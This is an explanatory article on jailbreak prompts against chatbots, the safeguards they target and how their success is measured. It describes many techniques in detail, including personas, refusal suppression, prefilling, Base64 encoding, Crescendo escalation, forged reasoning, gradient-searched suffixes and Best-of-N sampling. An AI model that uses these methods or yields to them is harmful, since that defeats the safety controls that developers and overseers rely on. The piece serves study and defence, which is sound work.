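# Jailbreak prompts against chatbots, and whether prompt-based controls can be eliminated

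## What a jailbreak is and what stands in its way

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok train them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add further safeguards around the system. A jailbreak gets past these protections using only text, so the attacker needs no access to the company's servers and often no technical skill. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to operating systems, where it means an exploit that gives a user more rights than the system should allow. Reddit users were sharing a famous early chatbot jailbreak, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, in 2022.

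At first, jailbreaks mostly caused embarrassment. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of blog posts, the programmer Simon Willison described the most common risk in March 2024 as a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into an ugly answer and publishes the picture. He could not think of a real crime that had depended on a model's help. But on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* (2026), officials believed they knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and has since redeployed Fable 5.

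### How a chat model answers

A language model continues text by computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the process with the longer text. To make a conversation, the application behind the chatbot joins everything into a single text, with special markers between the parts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes these parts. The system part, or system prompt, holds standing instructions from the developer or from an operator, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. The user part holds what the person typed, and the assistant part holds the chatbot's replies. If the model reasons before answering or fetches web pages, the reasoning and the pages get their own parts. The text ends where a new assistant part opens, and the model's continuation is the reply.

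These parts carry different authority. System instructions outrank user messages, and the model should use a fetched web page as information without following instructions in it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its ranking the "Chain of Command". Its documentation for programmers defines developer messages, which succeed system messages in its newer models, as instructions to follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". OpenAI (2024) specified that the application sets the role of each message, so a person in a chat window cannot simply label a message "system". But the markers don't enforce the ranking. They are part of the same text as everything else, and the model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to. Ye and colleagues found that this training is shallow, because a passage written in the style of a more trusted part can take on that part's authority, whatever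 its marker.

A model that has only been trained on a huge body of general text will continue a harmful passage as readily as a harmless one. Refusal training makes it more likely to decline harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists the usual methods: example conversations in which the assistant correctly declines, and reinforcement learning, in which people or other models grade the model's answers and training makes the well-graded kind more likely. After a request for weapon instructions, a refusal becomes likely and the instructions unlikely. But much of the underlying knowledge stays in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A jailbreak is a text that makes the compliant answer likely again.

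Model-level alignment is safe behaviour encoded in the model's weights, so it is present whatever the prompt contains. Willison gives the example of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that resisted harmful requests even without a system prompt.

Good refusal training has to teach a model to distinguish between requests that may concern the same facts. When OpenAI introduced its rules for model behaviour in 2024, it gave the example of shoplifting. The model should refuse a user who wants tips for stealing, but answer a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use that answer too. OpenAI accepted this risk and classed it as human misuse, which it could punish by acting against the account. The shopkeeper's question is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and refusing it would be an over-refusal.

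### One request, from prompt to account

Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical for use in a weapon. Developers use different safeguards, so the sequence below combines practices that xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have described.

Before the model responds, the application places the request beneath the system prompt. When programmers use Grok 4 Fast through its API, xAI puts a fixed safety policy before every conversation, followed by the operator's own instructions. In the policy, xAI instructs the model to decline queries that show clear intent to commit serious crimes, including those involving chemical weapons, and it adds a warning about jailbreaks. Anthropic publishes the core of its system prompts, and in one of them it limits refusals to cases where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Willison noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1, a September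 2026 model, had a new paragraph against giving guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs, and that other blocks of the prompt remain unpublished.

An input filter then checks the request. The filter is a classifier, usually a separate, smaller model that flags harmful text. xAI's filters reject whole classes of requests, including those about biological and chemical weapons. The conversation can continue after a flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the system hands the query to a less capable model.

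If the filter lets the request through, perhaps because the user has disguised it, the model's refusal training and the safety instructions above the request both push towards a refusal. If they fail, the model starts to write out the purification steps, and an output filter scores the answer as it is written. The output filter that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built for Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), updates its score at every token and cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter may still not get the answer past the output filter, because a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information in some form.

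The last safeguard is offline monitoring, which works more slowly than the others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and disruption of threats alongside trained refusals and classifiers. The model also refuses a wider range of requests about hacking from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Anthropic uses offline monitoring too, and controls who gets access to what. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the one for general use, against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both have the same weights, so the controls around them account for the difference in what a user can obtain.

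A prompt-level control is a safeguard that acts on the model's input. On that definition the safeguards divide as follows.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Prompt-level control? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | The text the model continues | Yes |
| Reminders inserted during a chat | The text the model continues | Yes |
| Input filter | The user's prompt, before any answer | Yes |
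| Refusal training | The model's weights | No |
| Output filter | The answer | No |
| Account monitoring and access controls | The user's history and permissions | No |

Some newer filters check both input and output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that first screens the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer in light of that prompt. Removing such a filter would remove both checks.

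The table lists both safety instructions and input filters under "yes", and a proposal to eliminate prompt-level controls could mean removing either. A safety instruction works only by influencing the main model. xAI reports that with its refusal policy in the system prompt, Grok 4 Fast reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. If further training produced the same refusals without the text, deleting the text would barely reduce safety, though the developer could no longer change the rule by editing a sentence. An input filter is a separate system with its own errors, and it can block a jailbreak that would work on the main model. Better training could replace the filter only if such jailbreaks stopped working. A developer could therefore sensibly drop the instruction and keep the filter. Dropping both would still leave the output filter and account monitoring.

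### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the chatbot break its developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party's text hijacks the user's assistant. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, gives the example of an assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends the user an email containing an instruction for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim and may never have seen the instruction.

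Much of the literature blurs jailbreaking and prompt injection. Rao and colleagues treated the terms as synonyms in 2023. Under their definition, a user jailbreaks a translation service by getting it to translate into Hindi when the developer had specified Spanish, although nobody would refuse to translate "Hello" into Hindi. Willison calls an attack an injection if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text, which covers some attacks by users on a developer's system prompt. Ye and colleagues count a user message that imitates a system prompt as both.

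For refusals, it matters who is attacking whom, because the defences differ. A classifier can learn to recognise requests for weapons because their content is suspicious. A request to forward sales figures is an ordinary office task, and it becomes an attack only when the wrong person makes it. For this reason, Willison warned companies against buying a filter trained on jailbreaks as protection from injections.

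### How to count a success

Testers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate. They take a fixed set of harmful requests (Ye and colleagues used one of 313), apply the jailbreak to each, and count how often the model really complies. Suppose the set contains 36 requests about one kind of weapon. Prompt A gets real answers to 30 of them, a success rate of 83%, while prompt B gets an answer to one, or 3%. Both results prove that the chatbot's safeguards are imperfect, but only prompt A would help someone complete a project with many steps.

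Prompt A is what researchers call a universal jailbreak, a reusable prompt or strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a person without expertise needs detailed help at many stages and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an occasional success is of little use to them. The threshold varies between studies. In Sharma and colleagues' contest, the main test was whether any attacker could get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got more than five answered to that standard. An attack with A's success rate of five in six would meet the second threshold but not the first.

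Success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per attempt or per request. Suppose a tester tries prompt B ten times on each of the 36 requests, and it works exactly once on 18 of them and never on the others. The prompt has succeeded in 18 of 360 attempts, or 5%, but it has worked at least once on 50% of the requests. Both figures are correct, and a reader who does not know which one a company has published can be wrong by a factor of ten.

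Whether a jailbreak works also depends on how much effort the attacker puts in. Willison reports on *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt their prompts to the defence over many rounds, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate on a list of old prompts is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe.

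People also dispute whether particular cases are jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, the technique behind the June 2026 order consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the government's report, thought the model was working as intended, since defenders need it to repair code. In another case, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken Fable 5 and obtained useful information on explosives, among other subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That test is stricter than getting the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It suits the company, but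 it has some merit, because a compliant answer may contain nothing that a library would not supply. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has four factors: the technique's breadth, the capability an attacker gains, the ease of turning the technique into a working attack, and the ease of finding it. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets the lowest rating, however broad it is.

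### The question and three answers to it

One position is that better alignment inside the model could make prompt-level controls unnecessary, because a model with sound enough trained refusals would need neither safety instructions nor input filters. Another is that developers should layer several safeguards in sequence, because each one, including trained refusals, misses some attacks that the others can stop. The sceptical position is that no control, whether in the prompt, the weights or a filter, will stop every jailbreak, so developers should plan for some to succeed.

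The companies do not fit neatly into these camps. OpenAI is close to the first when it writes that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" and that it wants models aligned well enough never to trigger the monitors, although that passage is about models that take unauthorised actions by themselves. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a rulebook for model behaviour, also states that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. Anthropic holds the second position and much of the third. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, expects someone to find universal ones eventually, and gives this as its reason for using several layers of defence.

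## Jailbreak techniques that people write by hand

A hand-written jailbreak can be a short story, a list of rules, an unfinished manual or a line of apparent gibberish. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced this variety to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or by writing something very unlikely to come next in ordinary text. Part of the conflict is built into the training. The method on which OpenAI based GPT-4 rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving too far from the original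 text predictor. Wei and colleagues therefore doubted that larger models or more data would solve the problem.

Mismatched generalization occurs because training on general text teaches a model far more skills than the later safety training covers. The model may learn to read a cipher or a rare language, for instance, without ever seeing an example of a refusal in that form. It may then answer a harmful request written in the cipher because it can understand the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form.

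To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, so the developers had already had the chance to train against them. The researchers read each response and recorded whether the model refused, gave an on-topic answer or did something unclear, but they did not check the answers for accuracy. Both models are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because several compare a technique with a version that lacks the feature thought to make it work. That is better evidence of why a technique works than a success rate alone. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their explanation as a prominent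 hypothesis.

### Personas, fiction and false authority

The DAN prompt of 2022 instructs ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Wei and colleagues attribute its effect to competing objectives. The prompt's many rules for playing the character exploit the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also makes the model begin its answers with the character's name, after which a reply in character is a more natural continuation than a refusal. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct jailbreak prompts, add that a model's safe behaviour depends partly on the setting established in training, where an assistant answers a user. A persona replaces that setting with another, and models are good at playing roles.

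Attackers can also put a harmful request inside fiction, with or without giving the model a new identity. They ask for a story in which a villain explains how to commit a crime, so that the harmful answer becomes dialogue. Developers cannot simply train the model to refuse all stories about crime, because users value its ability to write fiction. Claiming a respectable purpose has a similar effect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the example of requests that mention education or research, which strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful until it outweighs its tendency to be safe.

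Pretending was the most common technique on the early jailbreak forums. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat and found some form of pretending in 97% of them. They think it was common because it is easy, since the writer only has to invent a new setting for the question.

Developers can train a model to resist role-play, but the results suggest that the model may learn to recognise the role-play rather than the harmful request inside it. AIM, a popular prompt that has the model speak as Machiavelli, worked on 75% of Wei and colleagues' requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control question inside the same kind of prompt. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a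 similar result for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, which answered 39% of 160 forbidden questions when asked directly but none when the questions were inside AIM. On DeepSeek-V3, a more recent open model from China, AIM worked every time.

An attacker can also claim that the rules have changed, by saying that the chatbot is now in developer or administrator mode, or by posing as somebody entitled to an answer. Models have to adapt to instructions from people in charge, because operators legitimately set different rules for different products. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish between two ways of abusing this. A claim of authority in ordinary prose exploits the model's helpfulness and the susceptibility to social pressure that it picks up from human writing. A message laid out like a system prompt exploits the model's trained trust in that format.

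Skeleton Key, which Microsoft disclosed in June 2024, targets the model's rules as a whole. Russinovich (2024) explains in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* that it overrides the intent of the system message, so the model no longer behaves as the operator expects. Unlike a story, which disguises one question at a time, a new policy may affect every later question once the model has accepted it. Russinovich warned that the method could produce any kind of content.

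Liu and colleagues found that prompts that appealed to a special mode were among the strongest of their time. They tried each of the 78 prompts on 40 questions, five times each, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prompts that had ChatGPT simulate being jailbroken succeeded in 93.5% of attempts, the highest rate for any pattern. That rate comes from only 400 attempts, and it is slightly too high because a quarter of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered without any jailbreak. Without those questions, the rate is 91%.

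### Rules about the form of the answer

Refusal suppression states the request openly but restricts how the model may reply. The attacker forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. Because developers train models to follow instructions about style and wording, these rules make a typical refusal less likely. Once the model has begun to answer, its training on ordinary text makes it more likely to continue than to switch abruptly to a refusal. The technique worked on 25% of Wei and colleagues' requests with GPT-4. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, the prompt worked on none. Banning long words had a similar effect to refusal suppression, because the model's refusals were written in a formal style that the ban ruled out.

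An attacker can also dictate how the answer starts. An instruction to begin with a particular sentence looks harmless, so the model tends to obey it. If that sentence is an enthusiastic agreement, a refusal would be an odd continuation. Wei and colleagues found that this worked on 22% of the requests with GPT-4, compared with 6% when they replaced the agreement with a simple greeting. Claude v1.3 refused every time.

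Prefilling is a more forceful version, in which the attacker writes the first words of the chatbot's answer and the model continues from there. It usually requires the API, the interface that programmers use. Willison calls it his favourite jailbreaking technique. He quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4, in which the company reported that such attacks were "sometimes effective" and that Claude's ordinary chat interface did not allow them.

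In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested this attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A short, agreeable opening cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, to check whether the model still registered the requests as harmful. It did, and the requests it answered scored as high as those it had refused without the attack. The scores had to match because the model processes the request before it reaches the planted opening, and later text cannot change those earlier signals. Still, the result means that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

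Kwon then looked for the point at which the refusal fails. Adding the internal signal for harm back during the first half of the response restored refusals in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it during the second half restored only 6%. When Kwon blocked the early part of the response from drawing on the planted opening, the model often no longer produced the harmful continuation. In a version of the model without safety training, the same change cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary text continuation rather than by switching off a special safety mechanism. Most of these experiments used very small models. Larger open models kept slightly more of their refusals, 24% in a model of 7 billion parameters and 15% in one of 14 billion, but commercial chatbots are much larger still.

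Document completion relies on the same tendency without altering the chatbot's reply. The attacker asks the model to fill a gap in a text where the harmful answer belongs. Language models learn to complete documents long before they learn to act as assistants. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a fictitious technical handbook whose surrounding chapters establish the subject and tone. Attackers can also hide the question in a program and ask the model to predict the program's output. In Liu and colleagues' tests, program prompts had the lowest success rate of any pattern, 69%, because the disguise sometimes obscured the request and ChatGPT explained the program instead of answering the question.

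### Encodings and rare languages

Encodings are the clearest case of mismatched generalization. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and large models learn to read it because it is common on the internet. Safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in Base64. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-4 complied with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was. Encoding the answer seems to matter because what a model has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse, and a partial answer in Base64 contains fewer familiar cues.

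The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from this Base64 attack because it could not read the message, and its responses were unclear 91% of the time. GPT-4's better reading ability therefore created a new vulnerability. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model might be able to read it. FAR.AI's 2026 test set includes ROT13 among its standard disguises.

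Rare languages work the same way. Chu and colleagues translated their forbidden questions into Zulu and got answers to 76% of them from GPT-4, but only 18% from Vicuna, a small open model, and 1% from Google's PaLM2. A low success rate alone doesn't show whether a model is well defended or reads Zulu badly.

Attackers can also disguise parts of a sentence by replacing sensitive words with milder synonyms or splitting them into pieces that the model has to put back together. DrAttack, which breaks a question into innocuous-looking fragments, succeeded with 63% of Chu and colleagues' questions on average across nine models. AIM's average was about the same, but DrAttack was far more consistent. It still worked on 35% of the questions with Llama 3, where AIM failed completely.

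A disguise may also defeat an input filter, since a filter that cannot decode a message cannot recognise it as harmful. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Data from a public prompt injection contest suggest that attackers know disguises can defeat filters. Damianakis and Psounis found some form of disguise in 69% of a sample of contestants' attacks on an email assistant with working defences, compared with 5% of the texts in standard test collections. Personas and invented scenarios were rarer in the contest, at 4% against 14%. Hijacking an email assistant differs from extracting forbidden information, but in both cases a story does little to hide a suspicious request from a filter.

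### Invented history and gradual escalation

An application sends the model the whole conversation, so a programmer with API access can write the earlier turns, including replies the model never gave. Timm and colleagues use such turns to plant examples in which the assistant has already complied with similar requests. The technique exploits models' useful tendencies to learn from examples in the prompt and to stay consistent with the assistant's earlier messages, which they treat as their own. Someone using an ordinary chat window cannot insert real assistant turns but can write an imitation dialogue inside a single message.

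Crescendo produces the same kind of history, but with genuine replies. The user begins with an innocent question about the subject and asks for slightly more each time, often building on the chatbot's last answer. By the time the user makes the harmful request, it is only a small step beyond that answer, and the chatbot has been helpful throughout the conversation. Damianakis and Psounis classify the technique as commitment, after the principle of persuasion that people who have agreed to a small favour find it harder to refuse a larger one. In Wei and colleagues' terms, keeping the conversation consistent and helpful competes with safety. Mismatched generalization may also contribute, if a model has been trained more on refusing single requests than on stopping halfway through a long exchange.

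The simplest form of escalation needs no skill. Several of FAR.AI's jailbreaks end with a fixed message, such as a general request for more detail, which the attacker sends regardless of the chatbot's last reply. Because each message in an escalating conversation can look harmless, Timm and colleagues advise developers to build filters that use the conversation history.

### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

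Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they must rely on its conclusions for the reasoning to be useful. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this reliance. They had a second language model write a short passage that imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that a harmful request was permissible. They then added the passage to the request in a normal user message. They made one attempt per request and did not refine the prompts.

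They tried this on six OpenAI models, including three sizes of GPT-5. The requests alone and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning raised the success rate to above 80% for o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that justified the answer by the colour of the user's shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for passages that gave plausible reasons.

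The style of the forged passages did matter. Ye and colleagues had a model rephrase each passage to keep its argument but remove the vocabulary and sentence structure characteristic of the target's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. If the models had been responding to the argument, rephrasing it should have made little difference. If they had relied on the markers that separate the user's text from their own reasoning, neither version should have worked, because both were inside the user's message.

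Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model mistakes who wrote a piece of text. To observe it directly, they built probes for the internal signals that distinguish one role from another. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text between each role's markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. In the attacks, the forged reasoning had an average score of 79% as the model's own reasoning, higher than the 68% for its real reasoning. Rephrasing the forged reasoning lowered its score to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

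The finding may also explain some appeals to authority. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page for an AI agent to read and varied the words around it. Just stating that the command came from the user made the probes register it as more user-like. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered as least user-like and 70% of the time when it registered as most user-like. A system prompt also loses its special standing as it gets longer, because models identify text as system instructions partly by its position near the start.

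Role confusion may explain jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues' two failure modes do not. A model may have sound priorities and have seen many similar requests in training, yet still comply because it misjudges whose text it is reading. It is not yet known how many jailbreaks work this way. Ye and colleagues measured the internals of only four open models, and they left to later research the question of whether other families of attack depend on the same confusion.

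### Four ways to sort the same prompts

Researchers have published dozens of taxonomies of these techniques. Four of them show how much the categories depend on what the researchers wanted to know.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Basis for sorting | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat | What the prompt tries to do to the conversation | Ten patterns in three types: pretending, shifting attention to another task, and claiming higher privileges |
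| Chu and colleagues | 17 published attacks | How the attacker produces the prompt | Six: human-written, obfuscated, three kinds of automated generation, and changed generation settings |
| Timm and colleagues | 67 building blocks | The block's job in the finished prompt | 23 carry the request, 21 support it, 17 transform it and 6 follow up |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Texts for prompt injection | The part of the text that influences the model | Six: the instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the answer |

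Liu and colleagues' types are easy to recognise, but they separate the prompts poorly because 97% of the prompts contain some pretending. Chu and colleagues' scheme is better for judging how much work an attack takes and how varied its prompts will be. It is less useful for explaining why a prompt works, since a persona and a fake developer mode both count as human-written. Ten of its 17 attacks also fall outside the two hand-written categories, and most of those ten depend on automated search. Damianakis and Psounis come closest to sorting prompts by why they work, but they designed their scheme for prompt injections and left out collections of pure jailbreaks.

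Damianakis and Psounis also compared 44 earlier taxonomies, which contained 1,488 categories in total. Of these, 779 described how an attacker constructs the text, and the rest described something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Two taxonomies can therefore classify the same prompt in completely different ways and both be correct.

Real prompts can also combine techniques from several categories. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted 448 jailbreaks from forums, code repositories and chat groups, and needed a separate category for hybrids. FAR.AI's taxonomy avoids this problem by classifying the components of jailbreaks, several of which can appear in one prompt.

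### Combinations and patches

A jailbreak in FAR.AI's system starts with one of 23 blocks that can carry a harmful request, such as the incomplete handbook. The tester can then add any of 21 supporting blocks, including personas, false authority, refusal suppression and invented earlier turns. The tester can also apply at most one of 17 transformations, which change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. After the chatbot replies, the tester can send one of six follow-up messages.

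Each of the 21 supporting blocks can be included or left out, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible selections. Multiplying by the 23 request-carrying blocks gives 48 million. Multiplying again by 18 choices of transformation and seven of follow-up, counting "none" as a choice for each, gives about six billion. Many of these combinations don't fit together, but Timm and colleagues still count more than 100 million valid ones. They sampled 1,000 at random and had an expert put together another 500. Those 1,500 were enough to break some companies' flagship models but not others.

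Most of the 100 million combinations are probably bad jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found that some blocks lowered the success rate, and they allowed only one transformation because applying several can make a text unreadable. But some combinations work much better than any of their techniques alone. Wei and colleagues combined a dictated opening, refusal suppression and Base64. On Claude v1.3, these worked on 0%, 16% and 38% of the requests separately, and on 66% together. A more elaborate mixture reached 81% on Claude and 94% on GPT-4, and did about as well on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing it. One explanation is mismatched generalization. A model may have learned to resist each technique separately and still fail when several appear together, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning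 Alignment* sets out to test this explanation.

This makes it hard to defend a model by blocking known prompts. Liu and colleagues tested successive versions of DAN 200 times each. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, and version 9.0, which was only days newer, succeeded all 200 times. Both totals include 50 successes on questions that ChatGPT did not restrict. On the other 150 attempts, version 5.0 succeeded 29% of the time and version 9.0 always did. Liu and colleagues think version 5.0 did worse because OpenAI had learned to block its wording. Version 9.0 still had ChatGPT play the same unrestricted character.

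When FAR.AI's researchers build their tests, they take the idea behind a published jailbreak and write a new prompt around it. They expect prompts copied word for word from the internet to fail, since companies patch the ones that circulate widely. A patch against one wording teaches the model to recognise that wording but doesn't remove its ability to play a role, continue a document or read Base64. Developers would not want to remove those abilities, because customers use them every day.

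Ye and colleagues argue that trying to make the model discount the mechanism itself has a drawback. A model that cannot distinguish its own reasoning from a forgery can resist forgeries only by discounting everything that resembles reasoning, including its own. It would then follow its real conclusions less reliably, and its written reasoning would become a poorer guide to its next actions.

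## Jailbreaks found by repetition and automated search

A program can test thousands of possible jailbreak prompts, far more than a person can by hand. How it searches depends on what the attacker can see. With a copy of the model's weights, the program can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to help. An attacker who sees only the chatbot's answers can use a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on the refusals. An attacker can also ignore the refusals and vary the prompt at random until a version works.

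### Searching with the model's weights

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, added a suffix, a short string of tokens, to a harmful request. Their program searched for the suffix that made the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits the same weakness as a dictated opening.

The search uses gradients, which measure how a small change to a number inside the model would affect its output. Developers use them to adjust a model's weights during training. Zou and colleagues kept the weights fixed and used gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to agree. The estimates are rough because a token cannot change by a small amount, so the program tests many promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. One suffix found this way worked on 98% of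 100 new requests with Vicuna, and another worked on 84% with Llama 2.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main chatbots, so outsiders cannot run this search on them directly. But a jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on several requests and several open models at once, then tried them on commercial chatbots. GPT-3.5 answered 2% of 388 harmful requests without a suffix and 87% with at least one of four suffixes. GPT-4 went from 8% to 47%, but Claude 2 only reached 2%. Trying four suffixes raised these totals, as no single short suffix exceeded 47% on GPT-3.5 or 35% on GPT-4. Searching for longer did not always help, because after a certain point the suffixes became too specialised to the open models and transferred less well.

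### Searching with the chatbot's answers

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, replaced the gradients with a conversation between models. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model checks whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacking model is given the failed prompt and the answer and tries again. It uses familiar strategies, such as role-play and appeals to authority, so its prompts are readable.

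With at most 90 tries per request, this method broke GPT-4 on 48% of 100 requests and Gemini Pro on 73%, but it never worked on Claude 2. Against Vicuna it needed about ten queries per success, while the gradient search used about 256,000. Chao and colleagues also took prompts that had worked on one model and tried them on others:

| How they found the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Claude 2 |
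|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on Vicuna | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Attacking model against Vicuna | 52% | 27% | 25% | 0% |
| Attacking model against GPT-4 | 65% | – | 44% | 0% |

Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer better because they exploit meanings that different models share. The table supports this for GPT-4 and Gemini but not for GPT-3.5. Transfer also depends heavily on the target. Almost no transferred prompts worked on Claude 2 in either experiment, so a jailbreak of one company's model is weak evidence that another's is vulnerable.

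The attacking model may learn less from the refusals than the method's design suggests. *LIAR* (2024) analysed the method and attributes most of its success to trying many different initial prompts. Chao and colleagues' settings are consistent with that, because they found it effective to run 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each. The attacker's skill still matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* compared more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers, but that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

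### Trying again until something works

Best-of-N jailbreaking tries up to N random variations of a request, for example with changed capitalization or scrambled letters within words, until the model gives a harmful answer. It doesn't use gradients or adjust its variations in response to refusals. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it on 159 requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. At least one variation worked for 41% of them within 100 tries and for 78% within 10,000. With GPT-4o, 100 tries per request produced harmful answers to half of them, at a total cost of $9.

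The variations matter because chatbots choose their words partly at random, and changing the prompt adds further randomness. With 500 tries, varying the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged, depending on the model. But the successful prompts often worked by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, only 15% to 46% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model.

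To calculate the effect of repetition, let p be the probability that one try succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.001, the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000. The probability that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 3,000 tries, that chance rises to 95%.

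### Why the measured curves are flatter

Under this formula, the chance that a single request keeps failing falls exponentially with the number of tries. If all requests had the same p and 40% remained unbroken after 100 tries, only about 0.01% would remain unbroken after 1,000. But Hughes and colleagues found a much slower decline across their whole set of requests, close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries divides the failure rate by the same factor.

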